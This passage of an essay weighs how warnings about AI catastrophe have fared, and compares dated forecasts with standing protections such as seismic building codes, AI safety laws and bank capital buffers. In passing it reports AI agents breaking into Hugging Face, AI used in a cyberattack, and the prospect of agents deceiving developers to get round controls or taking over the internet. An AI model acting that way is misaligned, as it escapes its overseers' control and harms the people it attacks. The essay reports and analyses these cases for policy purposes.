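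An expiry date limits the disruption a warning causes and lets everyone see how the warning turned out. The risk remains after the warning expires, however. When the week-long December advisory ended, the government asked people to remain prepared, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Public Urged to Stay Vigilant after Quake Advisory Ends* (2025). A one-week period is useless for a danger that may be decades away, but a forecaster can still give a probability for the next year or the next five. A warning with no time period can never be proved wrong, so listeners cannot use it to judge whether the person giving it knows anything.

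Grace proposes dealing with careless alarmists by publishing each forecaster's warnings and scoring them together. A single warning of a 1 percent risk that passes without the event proves nothing, but if the odds were right, 300 in a row would do so only about 5 percent of the time. Japan would take many decades to issue 300 megaquake advisories, too long for the public to judge them by their outcomes. People can instead judge the agency's more frequent forecasts, such as those of aftershocks, and seismologists can check the 1 percent figure against what has followed similar earthquakes around the world.

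## How warnings about AI have fared

People have warned for years that AI could cause a catastrophe, and companies have kept releasing more powerful systems without one. A warning is a false alarm only if it was for a stated period and the event did not happen in that period. Several of the best-known warnings about AI had no stated period, so they are not false alarms, although critics say that the people giving the warnings have cried wolf.

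The table covers eight warnings about AI. Some forecast harm, while others forecast only what AI would be able to do and can come true without anyone being harmed.

| Warning | Forecast | Probability | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-2, 2019 | Harm: fake news, impersonation, spam | None | None |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Harm: "profound risks", including loss of control | None | None |
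| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Harm: human extinction | None | None |
| Amodei, early 2025 | Capability: AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything | "Most likely", a month later "possibly" | 2026 or 2027 |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Both: runaway AI progress, with human extinction in one ending | None in the title | 2027 |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Harm: AI "could kill us all" | None | End of the decade |
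| Hubinger, September 2026 | Harm: human extinction | Over 10 percent | Within ten years |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Capability: AI agents able to take over the internet | None | 6 to 12 months |

None of these dates had passed by December 2026, so it is too early to call any of the dated warnings a false alarm. Less prominent people have probably made worse predictions, which a full audit would have to include.

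### Warnings without dates

GPT-2 was a language model that could write a page or more of coherent text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI declined to release the full version because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam. The company was not sure this was the right decision. It knew other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to gain time for discussion.

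Some AI researchers called this a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). The digital rights group EFF criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without giving evidence for them.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages, and the full model after nine months. By then it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", and many people now remember GPT-2 as a false alarm. The finding is weaker evidence about the full model than it sounds, because until then the public had only the smaller versions. But people found the largest of those nearly as credible, rating its text 6.72 out of 10 in a Cornell University survey, against 6.91 for the full model's.

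OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as models wrote more coherently, and this happened with later systems. In 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its AI in a cyberattack on about 30 companies and government agencies (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). Fortune reported in October 2026 that AI-made material in the American midterm campaign included a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. OpenAI correctly predicted the kind of harm but expected it from too early a model, and the mistake led to little more than a nine-month wait.

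The two famous statements of 2023 are harder to judge. The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a pause of at least six months. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that preventing extinction by AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement.

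Asking for precautions is different from predicting disaster without them, just as a family can insure its house without predicting a fire. The lack of a catastrophe since 2023 therefore doesn't refute either statement, though no year without one ever could. The letter, however, also described an "out-of-control race" and said the time for limits was now. Readers who took this to mean that catastrophe was close may reasonably feel misled.

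### Forecasts of what AI can do

In January 2025, Amodei wrote that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later he wrote that AI amounting to a country of geniuses in a data centre would "possibly" exist by then, and almost certainly by 2030. Ord's essay for Forethought quotes both forecasts. "Most likely" suggests better than even odds, while "possibly" could mean one in five. Semafor reported that in January 2026 he argued world-transforming AI could be two years away. That would be right at the end of his original window.

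That window has another year left. AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies, as Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproven since 1859. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain proof-checking software, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

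But "almost all things" is a demanding standard. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested models on questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right across repeated tries and slightly altered versions. Amodei's forecast has not yet come true, but it looks much more plausible than it did in early 2025.

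Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, thought such dates absurd. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he reprints his objections from the summer of 2025. He wrote that models miscounted letters, made illegal chess moves and reasoned badly about causes, and that he saw no evidence that they could outcompete scientists. He found it unbelievable that all these problems would be solved within two to three years. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence against his point about scientists, but his forecast fails only if every one of the problems is solved by the middle of 2028.

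*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is harder to mark right or wrong because it is a story. It describes how a company might use AI to speed up AI research until the systems far surpass people. That process has begun. Amodei says that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Those models are still far from the superintelligence in the story, but *AI 2027* identified the right mechanism to worry about.

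### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, saying that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Overton, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher quits over AI safety fears*). Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans "within the next decade" at above 10 percent (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*), and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, that is, making sure it does what people intend. The estimate concerns future systems, and Hubinger considered current risks low (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*).

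The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's date and attributes both to Coxon, although the article's opening summary keeps them apart. Coxon's "the end of the decade" means 2030, while Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to 2036. The mistake more than doubles the implied annual risk, from about 1 percent (10 percent over ten years) to about 2.5 percent (10 percent by the end of 2030).

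Veiga, writing for the Associated Press, kept the ten-year period but also credited the estimate to Coxon. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) correctly attributed it to a colleague who had stayed. In 2031, people may wrongly remember Coxon as having made a failed prediction.

On 12 September, Amodei warned that AI agents could take over the internet. His warning will be the first to reach its deadline, in September 2027 at the latest. Because it is about what agents are able to do, evaluators could test it on an isolated network without waiting for an attack. If no takeover has happened by the deadline, such a test would help to show whether Amodei was wrong or whether better safeguards had kept capable agents under control.

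### The trouble with naming a year

The year in the title *AI 2027* came from Kokotajlo's older median estimate for when AI could do almost all remote jobs. By the time *AI 2027* was written, his median had moved later, and 2027 had become an illustrative early date. Many news outlets nevertheless reported it as a precise prediction, as Ord notes in Forethought.

Kokotajlo has been open about the probabilities and how they change. Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast for AI that matches top experts had a median of 2030. The most likely year was 2028, but the chance of arrival by then was only 27 percent. By November, Kokotajlo had moved towards earlier dates again. Somebody who asks for "the year" could get 2028 or 2030 from the same forecast, and would probably treat either as a deadline. Ord observes that most people take a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing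 has happened.

How much trust should a forecaster lose when such a date passes? Suppose that a forecaster gives a 27 percent chance of arrival by the end of 2028, a sceptic gives 5 percent, and a listener considers them equally likely to be right. If nothing has arrived by then, the forecaster had given that outcome a probability of 73 percent and the sceptic 95 percent. By Bayes' rule, the listener's trust in the forecaster becomes

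0.73 / (0.73 + 0.95) ≈ 0.43.

This is a small fall from 50 percent. But suppose the public heard "AI will arrive by 2028" and took it to mean a 90 percent chance. Then the same quiet outcome had a probability of only 10 percent on the forecaster's supposed view, and trust becomes

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.95) ≈ 0.10.

A forecaster whom people understood correctly could make eight independent 27 percent forecasts, have none come true, and still keep slightly more trust than this. If AI did arrive by 2028, trust in that forecaster would rise to 84 percent, because 27 percent is much more than 5 percent. A misheard forecaster risks losing nearly all of their trust, when they would have risked little and could have gained a lot if understood correctly.

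Ord expects some of this damage in 2027, because so many people heard of the scenario. He fears that if transformative AI does not arrive until 2035, politicians may by then regard the people who warned about it as discredited, just when those people need to be heard.

Defenders of vivid dates reply that an undated warning can't be checked and persuades nobody. They are right that it can't be checked. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and 75 years later his prediction is neither confirmed nor refuted. A legislator deciding on this year's budget can't do much with "eventually". *AI 2027* reached a large audience that would probably never have opened a paper with a probability distribution, and a concrete story lets readers argue about each step.

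Undated warnings do move people. The extinction statement had no date, and Veiga reports that more than 350 researchers and executives signed it. But it gave no guidance on how soon to act. A forecaster can give that guidance without picking a single year. Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, for example, was a 1 in 10 chance within a year, even odds by 2030 and a 1 in 10 chance of waiting more than 25 years. That is almost as easy to quote as a single date, though journalists might still quote only the first part. People could also check it against events as the years pass.

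Giving a probability can also mislead people. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that people who hear "10 percent" from Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, assume it is an expert estimate, even though nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Hinton considered the figure not unreasonable, but even he told the BBC that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Without a number, however, a warning that AI "could" kill everyone might mean one chance in ten or one in a million, and those call for very different precautions. Hubinger did label the number a personal view, but a range and some reasons would also have helped.

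### The charge that alarm is advertising

Some critics think that AI companies exaggerate the danger on purpose to make their products seem powerful. *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) quotes the columnist Brian Merchant, who wrote in March 2023 that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served the marketing strategy of someone in Altman's position. The article also mentions a second motive, influence over regulation, since social media companies used to ask for regulation and then help officials write the laws.

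The campaign group Pull the Plug has published one of the angriest criticisms of these warnings. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) calls them "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that promotes a technology, and complains that journalists repeat round numbers without asking for evidence. Jones also lists failed predictions by technology bosses. Bill Gates said in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years, and Elon Musk said fifteen years ago that a person would walk on Mars within ten years. Because those were promises, they are weak evidence of whether executives exaggerate dangers, but they are a good reason to distrust the dates executives give.

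The timing of Amodei's September essay made the charge easier to believe. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. Its initial public offering followed in November, and the Associated Press called it the biggest ever.

A warning can be both self-serving and true. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) conclude in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that AI bosses may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may also kill everyone. Similarly, a smoke alarm company profits from fear of fires, but house fires are still a real danger. A speaker's motive is a reason to give the warning less weight and look for other evidence, but it does not show that the danger is unreal.

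Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that Amodei would issue a warning like September's if the danger were serious, and a 60 percent chance if it were not, because the warning is good for business either way. A listener who thought there was a 50 percent chance that the danger was serious should then raise that estimate to only 57 percent, because Amodei would probably have issued the warning even if the danger were not serious.

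People with less to gain have said much the same thing. Hinton quit Google in 2023 to speak freely, and Coxon left the AI industry. Many signatories of the extinction statement were university researchers. A warning is better evidence when the speaker gives something up to make it, but a company with thousands of employees will probably have a few who quit in alarm, whether or not they are right. Academics can also benefit from attention.

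Announcing that the company has no plan for controlling its future product, as Hubinger did, would also be odd advertising. In the 1880s, Thomas Edison frightened the public about his rivals' alternating current but insisted that his own direct current was safe. Anthropic's position is partly similar, however, because it presents itself as the careful developer in a dangerous industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that many recruits joined because of Anthropic's reputation for responsible practices, so by his account that reputation helps the company compete.

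Outside evaluators with access to a developer's systems can check its claims whatever its motives, so the public has to take less on trust. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Karpf's objection to letting the industry police itself would apply even if every executive were sincere, and a government can accept a company's warning without letting that company write the rules.

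### Whether people still listen

Jones says the public increasingly does not know what to believe, but cites no poll showing a decline in trust. People usually cite figures on concern about AI or support for regulation instead. The Center for AI Safety mentioned a 2023 poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future, and Jones mentions 89 percent public support for regulation. A person might support regulation because of copyright theft or job losses and still think talk of extinction is nonsense.

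Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (2026), based on polling in August, found that 91 percent of the company's responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. The gap may mean that the public discounts what AI companies say about the future, or only that most people have not thought much about it. The poll preceded the September warnings and concerned a benefit of AI, so it can't show how those warnings affected trust.

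On 14 September, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On 4 October he announced an AI task force under the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

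Trump's position changed less than the shift from "hoax" to "guardrails" suggests. Veiga reports that Trump had acknowledged a need for some regulation the day before the "hoax" remark. But his government has taken some practical steps. Amodei says that the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and that its Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps like embedding evaluators across the industry.

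AI executives have moved further towards supporting a slowdown. The heads of the major AI companies did not support the 2023 pause letter, according to the Los Angeles Times. Within days of Amodei's essay, Altman, Musk and Hassabis had all endorsed slowing down or spoken well of the proposal, Samrat X and Sharma report. Others were hostile. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", repeating the charge of self-interest.

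The September warnings led news broadcasts and drew a response from the president, which is good evidence that earlier warnings had not destroyed the credibility of everyone who worries about AI. The reaction is poor evidence that trust is intact, because the warnings followed the July attack on Hugging Face and a summer of very rapid progress, and politicians may have been reacting more to those events than to the people describing them. Politicians also had voters, companies and China to think about. The response might have been stronger without the earlier warnings.

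Surveys could separate these explanations by asking the same people, before and after the end of 2027, which date they think AI researchers gave, how likely they think researchers considered that date, and whether they would believe the next warning. If trust fell mainly among people who remembered a firm deadline, the likely cause would be poor communication. If trust fell about as much among people who had understood the odds, that would suggest they were judging the warnings by the outcome.

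## Protection that is always in force: the lesson of earthquake codes

Many warnings give the wrong date, and for decades some seismologists hoped to predict correctly when earthquakes would happen. Two of the most ambitious attempts were at Parkfield, a village on California's San Andreas Fault, and in Tokai, a stretch of coast southwest of Tokyo. Both failed. Earthquake safety now depends mostly on building codes, which protect people whenever the earthquake comes.

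### The attempt to predict dates

Parkfield had earthquakes of about magnitude 6 in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average 21.9 years apart. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, Bakun and Lindh (1985) fitted a line to these dates and extended it to forecast the next earthquake for January 1988, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.2 years on either side. A national panel endorsed the forecast, and the US Geological Survey notified the state of California.

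The earthquake came on 28 September 2004, more than eleven years after the forecast window closed (USGS, *September 28, 2004—M 6.0 earthquake captured*). The forecast was right about the place and the size, but its timing "clearly failed", according to CISN, California's seismic network. The dense array of instruments around Parkfield detected no obvious precursor.

The window was narrow partly because Bakun and Lindh left out the 1934 earthquake. It had come after only 12 years, so they treated it as an early failure of the fault and fitted their line to the other five. An ordinary 95 percent range based on all the intervals between earthquakes would have run from just after the 1966 earthquake to about 2010. That range would have included 2004, but it would have been too wide to plan around.

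Bakun and Lindh also found that earthquakes with similar slip were followed by waits of 12 and 32 years. This counts against the idea that a bigger slip means a longer wait, and the higher of Japan's two official ranges for the Nankai Trough is based on that idea.

The Tokai forecast began in 1976, when researchers argued that the fault under Suruga Bay had last broken in 1854 and could break again at any time. In 1978 Japan passed a law to prepare for an earthquake that scientists would predict two or three days ahead. The Japan Meteorological Agency would watch for slow movement on the fault, which in theory comes before the main rupture. If it found any, the prime minister would declare a warning. Trains would then stop at the nearest safe station, police would keep cars out of the area and people would leave the tsunami zones.

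The agency never activated the system, according to The Japan Times (2017). In August 2017 an expert panel reporting to Japan's Cabinet Office found no established way to predict an earthquake's time, place or size with high confidence, even for Tokai alone. Nobody had ever reliably observed the expected slow movement before a large earthquake. A second report in September concluded that the emergency plans based on prediction had to change. *New Information which will be issued for coming Nankai Trough Earthquake* (Kamaya, 2019) describes the replacement system, which later produced the advisory of August 2024.

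The failed forecast led to stronger buildings, which are safer whenever an earthquake comes. From 1980 the government gave extra money to strengthen schools and welfare homes in the Tokai area, and Shizuoka became the most "quake-ready" prefecture in Japan, according to Government Technology. But the next disaster struck Kobe, far outside the area, in 1995. Parliament then passed a law that assumed a great earthquake could happen anywhere, and the extra money became available nationwide. In 2019, the Cabinet Office's *Preparedness for Nankai Trough Major Earthquakes* reported that preparing for earthquakes that come without warning signs would be most effective.

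### How a code works without a date

A seismic code sets out how strong a new building must be. In the United States, the calculation behind it has three parts.

Seismologists first estimate how often shaking of each strength will occur at each place, based on nearby faults, the frequency of earthquakes of each size and the way shaking spreads. Engineers then estimate how likely a building is to collapse at each strength of shaking, partly from thousands of computer simulations. Finally, the code's writers choose a tolerable risk, which NEHRP's *New “Risk-Targeted” Seismic Maps Introduced into Building Codes* (2012) gives as about a 1 percent chance of collapse over an assumed building life of 50 years.

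The table shows the calculation for an imaginary site.

| Shaking | How often it happens | Chance that it brings the building down | Chance of collapse per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Once in 100 years | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| Strong | Once in 500 years | 5% | 0.010% |
| Extreme | Once in 2,500 years | 20% | 0.008% |

The last column adds up to 0.02 percent a year. Over 50 years, the chance of collapse is 1 − exp(−50 × 0.0002), or about 1 percent, so this building meets the target. If the total were higher, the mapmakers would raise the shaking that engineers must design for and repeat the calculation until the 50-year chance fell to about 1 percent. An engineer then only has to look up the site on the finished map.

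A 1 percent risk for each building can still mean a catastrophe for a city. Among 100,000 buildings that all meet the target, 1,000 would collapse over 50 years on average, perhaps most of them in a single earthquake. The target covers only collapse, so a building that meets it can still be damaged beyond repair.

Knowing the date of an earthquake would rarely change how a new building should be built. Suppose that making an office block strong enough adds 2 percent to its price during construction, while strengthening it later would cost 10 percent. If the owner knew that the earthquake was 40 years away, they could build a weak block now and strengthen it just before then. But at a discount rate of 3 percent, the later work would cost the equivalent of 3.1 percent today, so building a strong block at once would still be cheaper. Waiting would save money only if the work could be put off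 for about 54 years, longer than the building's assumed life. A date would be far more useful for precautions that people can't keep up for long, such as leaving town.

Codes still depend on estimates of how often earthquakes happen, and those can be wrong. *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes* argues that the model behind the Parkfield forecast has failed comprehensive tests, yet official hazard calculations use modified versions that are harder to disprove. But a code can still protect people when the estimate is fairly far off, whereas an evacuation eleven years too early would protect nobody. If every level of shaking were twice as common as the map assumed, the building in the table would have a 2 percent chance of collapse instead of 1 percent.

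American codes also compromise on the risk target near major faults, where they cap the shaking that engineers must design for. The cap leaves the risk higher mainly in coastal California, according to *Risk-targeted alternatives to deterministic ground motion caps in U.S. seismic provisions* (2020). In *Implications of seismic design values for economic losses*, Cook, Liel and colleagues (2019) found that design values at the capped sites they studied were up to 30 percent below what the risk target would require, and expected losses were up to 40 percent higher.

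### The buildings that are already there

A new earthquake code protects each new building from the day it opens but does nothing for old ones, so it can take decades to protect a city. If a city replaced 2 percent of its buildings each year, about half would still predate the code 35 years later.

In 2015, Los Angeles passed a law requiring owners to strengthen existing buildings that are vulnerable to earthquakes. It covers about 13,500 wooden buildings with a weak ground floor, often one that is mostly open parking, and about 1,400 older concrete buildings that are brittle enough to collapse suddenly. Owners don't have to act until the city sends them an order, according to Chau's summary of the law. Among the wooden buildings, the city gave priority to apartment blocks with more than 16 homes.

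Owners of the wooden buildings have two years from the order to obtain permits and seven to finish the work, according to Partner ESI, an engineering consultancy. Owners of the concrete buildings have 25 years. If the chance of a damaging earthquake were 2 percent a year, it would be 13 percent over seven years and 39 percent over 25.

If the city knew the earthquake was two years away, it would empty its worst concrete buildings now, and if it knew the earthquake was 60 years away, owners could replace most of them in the ordinary course of business. Without a date, the city has to weigh the risk to tenants against the cost to owners, which can be high. For eight concrete buildings that Los Angeles owns, Fierce (2024), in *Project Establishment and Funding Request*, asked for $1.6 million, or $200,000 a building, for studies, estimates and drawings before any construction.

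Progress is also hard to track. The Los Angeles Times' *Los Angeles’ building earthquake retrofit data have been outdated for years* (2024) reports that after the newspaper published a map based on the city's records, several owners complained that it showed their retrofitted buildings as unretrofitted. In neighbouring Culver City, the owners of 462 buildings had received notices by January 2026. According to Culver City's *Seismic Retrofit Program*, 68 of these buildings were exempt, and the owners of 58 of the other 394, about 15 percent, had completed the work.

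### Kobe in 1995 and Turkey in 2023

The Kobe earthquake killed more than 6,000 people. Over 80 percent of the victims were crushed, mostly in collapsing homes, according to Japan's Cabinet Office. Japan had tightened its building code in 1981. In one badly hit part of the city, more than 60 percent of the wooden buildings built before then suffered major damage. In a survey covering all types of building, about 29 percent of those built under the old code collapsed or were severely damaged, compared with about 8 percent of newer ones. The stricter code probably accounts for only part of the difference, because older wooden houses had also had more time to rot.

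Turkey had modern codes too, but enforced them poorly. The earthquakes of 6 February 2023 killed more than 50,000 people there. Under a 2018 amnesty, owners could pay a fee to legalise buildings that broke the planning rules. The law made owners responsible for whether these buildings could survive an earthquake, but did not require them to prove it. Inspection was also weak, because until 2019 builders could in practice choose the private firm that checked their work.

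It is hard to say how many deaths the amnesty caused. President Erdoğan said that 98 percent of the collapsed buildings dated from before 1999. If he was right, the main failure was the failure to strengthen or replace old buildings. In some places the ground also shook harder than the code required buildings to withstand. But an amnesty that legalises unsafe buildings without an engineering check removes a good opportunity to find and repair them.

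### Costs and benefits

In *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019), the National Institute of Building Sciences compared American building codes of 2018 with those of around 1990. It estimated that the newer earthquake requirements save about $12 for every extra dollar they cost. The ratio is so high partly because making a building stronger is cheap while it is still being designed.

Japan's Cabinet Office has estimated how much destruction stronger buildings would prevent. In its 2012 worst case for the Nankai Trough, 79 percent of buildings met modern standards and shaking destroyed 627,000. If all buildings met those standards, the number would fall to 118,000. Strengthening about a fifth of the buildings would therefore prevent four fifths of the destruction from shaking. Together with securing furniture, it would reduce deaths from building damage from 82,000 to 15,000. But the tsunami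 could kill 230,000 people, and stronger buildings would prevent few of those deaths. The number would fall to 46,000 only if everyone left immediately for high ground or tall buildings.

The full set of precautions, including circuit breakers that cut the power in an earthquake, would reduce the economic damage by about 102 trillion yen. With the formula for one-time investments and a discount rate of 3 percent, that reduction is worth about 19 trillion yen today at the lowest hazard rate implied by the official ranges and 73 trillion at the highest. Seismologists' tenfold disagreement about the hazard therefore changes the justified budget by a factor of about four. Any programme that delivers the full set for less than 19 trillion yen is worthwhile even at the lowest rate, before counting the lives it would save, provided it takes effect quickly.

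### Standing duties on AI developers

Some AI companies already have legal duties that apply regardless of when anyone expects dangerous AI to arrive. The main duties are in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

| Law | In force | Main duties for developers of the most advanced models | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
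| SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; protect whistleblowers | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Test models, reduce serious risks and protect models from theft | "Without undue delay" | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

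Like a seismic code, these laws are permanent and apply without anyone having to predict a date. They differ most in how they set the target. A Californian developer must publish the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, but it chooses those thresholds itself. A building code written this way would require builders to state how likely their towers were to collapse, and to keep to that figure, but would set no maximum. Such rules are still useful because outsiders can compare companies and catch one that breaks its promises, though a careless company can comply by promising little.

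Inspection is another weak point. SB 53 requires the largest developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any. A company that uses them voluntarily can usually choose which ones, as Turkish builders could once choose their inspectors. The fines are also small. California's strictest duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million a year, and a $1 million fine is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest of these.

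Codes improve because engineers study damaged buildings after each earthquake, including those that only cracked. Incident reports could serve the same purpose for AI, but the definition of a serious incident in California's SB 53 leaves out many near misses. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Under SB 53, such an attack would have to be reported only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring confidential reports of any serious escape or theft, whether or not anyone is hurt.

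Protecting model weights from theft is a particularly good candidate for a permanent rule. Criminals and foreign governments have reasons to steal today's models, so good security is valuable even if transformative AI is decades away. Good security also takes a long time to put in place.

AI rules have an advantage over building codes because a new requirement can soon cover most of the systems people use, though not models whose weights are already public. AI companies replace their leading models within months, while a city may need half a century to replace its old buildings.

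### Where the comparison breaks down

Nobody can fill in a table for AI like the one for shaking and collapse, because there is no agreed estimate of how often a dangerous situation will arise or how likely a given safeguard is to fail when it does. If a law limited the risk of catastrophe to 1 percent in 50 years, nobody could check whether it was being met.

A country can write a building code without a modern hazard map or a target for the chance of collapse. Japan had neither in 1924, the year after an earthquake destroyed much of Tokyo, when it began requiring engineers to design each building for a sideways force equal to a tenth of its weight. AI rules could start in the same way, with specific requirements for testing and security that inspectors can check. But the Japanese engineers had just seen which buildings stood and which fell, and AI regulators have had no comparable event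 to learn from.

AI safeguards will also improve more slowly because there are fewer events to learn from. The Cabinet Office's experts could draw on 1,368 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more worldwide between 1900 and mid-2016, about one a month. AI incidents provide some evidence of how safeguards fail, but small failures may be a poor guide to large ones. For example, if a model can't yet deceive its developers, they can't use it to find out whether their tests would catch one that can.

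The most serious difference is that AI companies can increase the hazard themselves by training more dangerous models, even while meeting every safety requirement. If a rule halves the chance that a dangerous ability leads to catastrophe, but new models make such abilities four times as common over the next year, the risk doubles.

A fixed rule can therefore protect people less each year without anyone breaking or weakening it. American building codes come out in new editions every three years, and committees reconsider the rules behind the earthquake maps about once a decade, as the Building Seismic Safety Council's *BSSC Project 17 Final Report* describes. That is fast enough for faults that have hardly changed in thousands of years, but an AI rule on the same schedule could be several generations of models out of date before its first revision.

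## Reserves built in calm times: the lesson of bank capital buffers

Banking crises are as hard to date as earthquakes, and many regulators no longer rely on predicting them. Instead, they require banks to build up a reserve in calm times, called a releasable buffer, which banks may draw down in a crisis. Regulators relax this requirement when the crisis arrives, unlike a building code, which stays in force through an earthquake.

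### Selling at the first warning

Greenspan (1996) gave one of the most famous warnings in finance when he asked, in *The Challenge of Central Banking in a Democratic Society*, how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance has unduly escalated asset values". He chaired the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, and share prices had risen by more than 64 percent in two years. Elfenbein (2014), in *Irrational Exuberance Turns 18*, recalls that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.64 percent the next day. The market then climbed for more than three years.

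| Date | S&P 500 | Change since the speech |
|---|---|---|
| 5 December 1996, the speech | 744 | |
| 24 March 2000, the peak | 1,527 | +105% |
| 9 October 2002, the low after the crash | 777 | +4% |
| 27 February 2009, during the financial crisis | 735 | −1% |

The levels for 1996 and 2009 come from Calculated Risk's *Party Like It's ... 1996* (2009), the peak from Crossing Wall Street's *Recent March Turning Points*, and the 2002 low from the Los Angeles Times' *Market Highlights (and Lows) in 2002*.

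An investor who sold on the day of Greenspan's speech missed a doubling of prices, and even at the bottom of the crash the index was 4 percent higher than when they sold. If cash earned 4 percent interest a year and shares paid dividends of 1.5 percent, $100 in cash would have grown to about $126 by October 2002, and $100 in shares to about $114. Selling therefore left an investor slightly ahead, but only if they waited almost six years and also timed their return correctly, buying back near the bottom. In March 2000 the same investor would have had $114, while someone who had kept their shares would have had about $214, based on Elfenbein's figure for the whole American market. Anyone who had borrowed shares and sold them, hoping to buy them back for less, would have had to pay twice the sale price.

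The forecast behind the speech also failed. According to Project Syndicate's *Semi Rational Exuberance*, the economist Robert Shiller, whose arguments persuaded Greenspan, had predicted that American shares would return nothing after inflation over the following decade. Shares did much better than that. R Street's *Alan Greenspan’s ‘irrational exuberance,’ then and now* points out that in February 2009 the Nasdaq index was 21 percent lower, after inflation, than at the time of the speech. People who thought technology shares were overpriced in 1996 could then claim to have been right, but only after twelve years and in a crisis that had started with mortgages.

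Greenspan worried less about share prices than about the damage a crash could do to the wider economy. He noted that the 1987 crash had done the economy little harm. A regulator who can't tell when prices will fall can still try to make sure that banks survive the fall.

### How the buffer works

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that it doesn't have to pay back, mostly money from shareholders and profits it has kept. Suppose a bank has lent out €100, of which €92 came from depositors and other creditors and €8 from shareholders. If €5 of the loans go bad, the shareholders' stake falls to €3 and the depositors lose nothing. If €10 go bad, the bank can't repay everyone. The bank has lent out the shareholders' €8 along with the rest, so its capital is not a reserve of cash.

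Regulators set required capital as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one of the same size. In 2010 the Basel Committee, which writes international standards for banks, added the countercyclical capital buffer. Each country's authorities raise this extra requirement when lending is growing dangerously fast, usually giving banks a year to comply. In a crisis they can cut it to zero immediately.

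Cutting the buffer requirement matters because banks under pressure tend to stop lending. Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of €1,000, a basic requirement of 10 percent and a buffer of 2 percent, and holds €120 of capital. It then loses €20 on bad loans, leaving €100 of capital and €980 of assets. At 12 percent, €100 can support only €833 of assets, so the bank would have to shrink by about 15 percent. If every bank did this at once, sound companies would lose credit and more loans would go bad. When the regulator releases the buffer, the requirement falls to 10 percent, so €100 can support €1,000 of assets and the bank can carry on lending.

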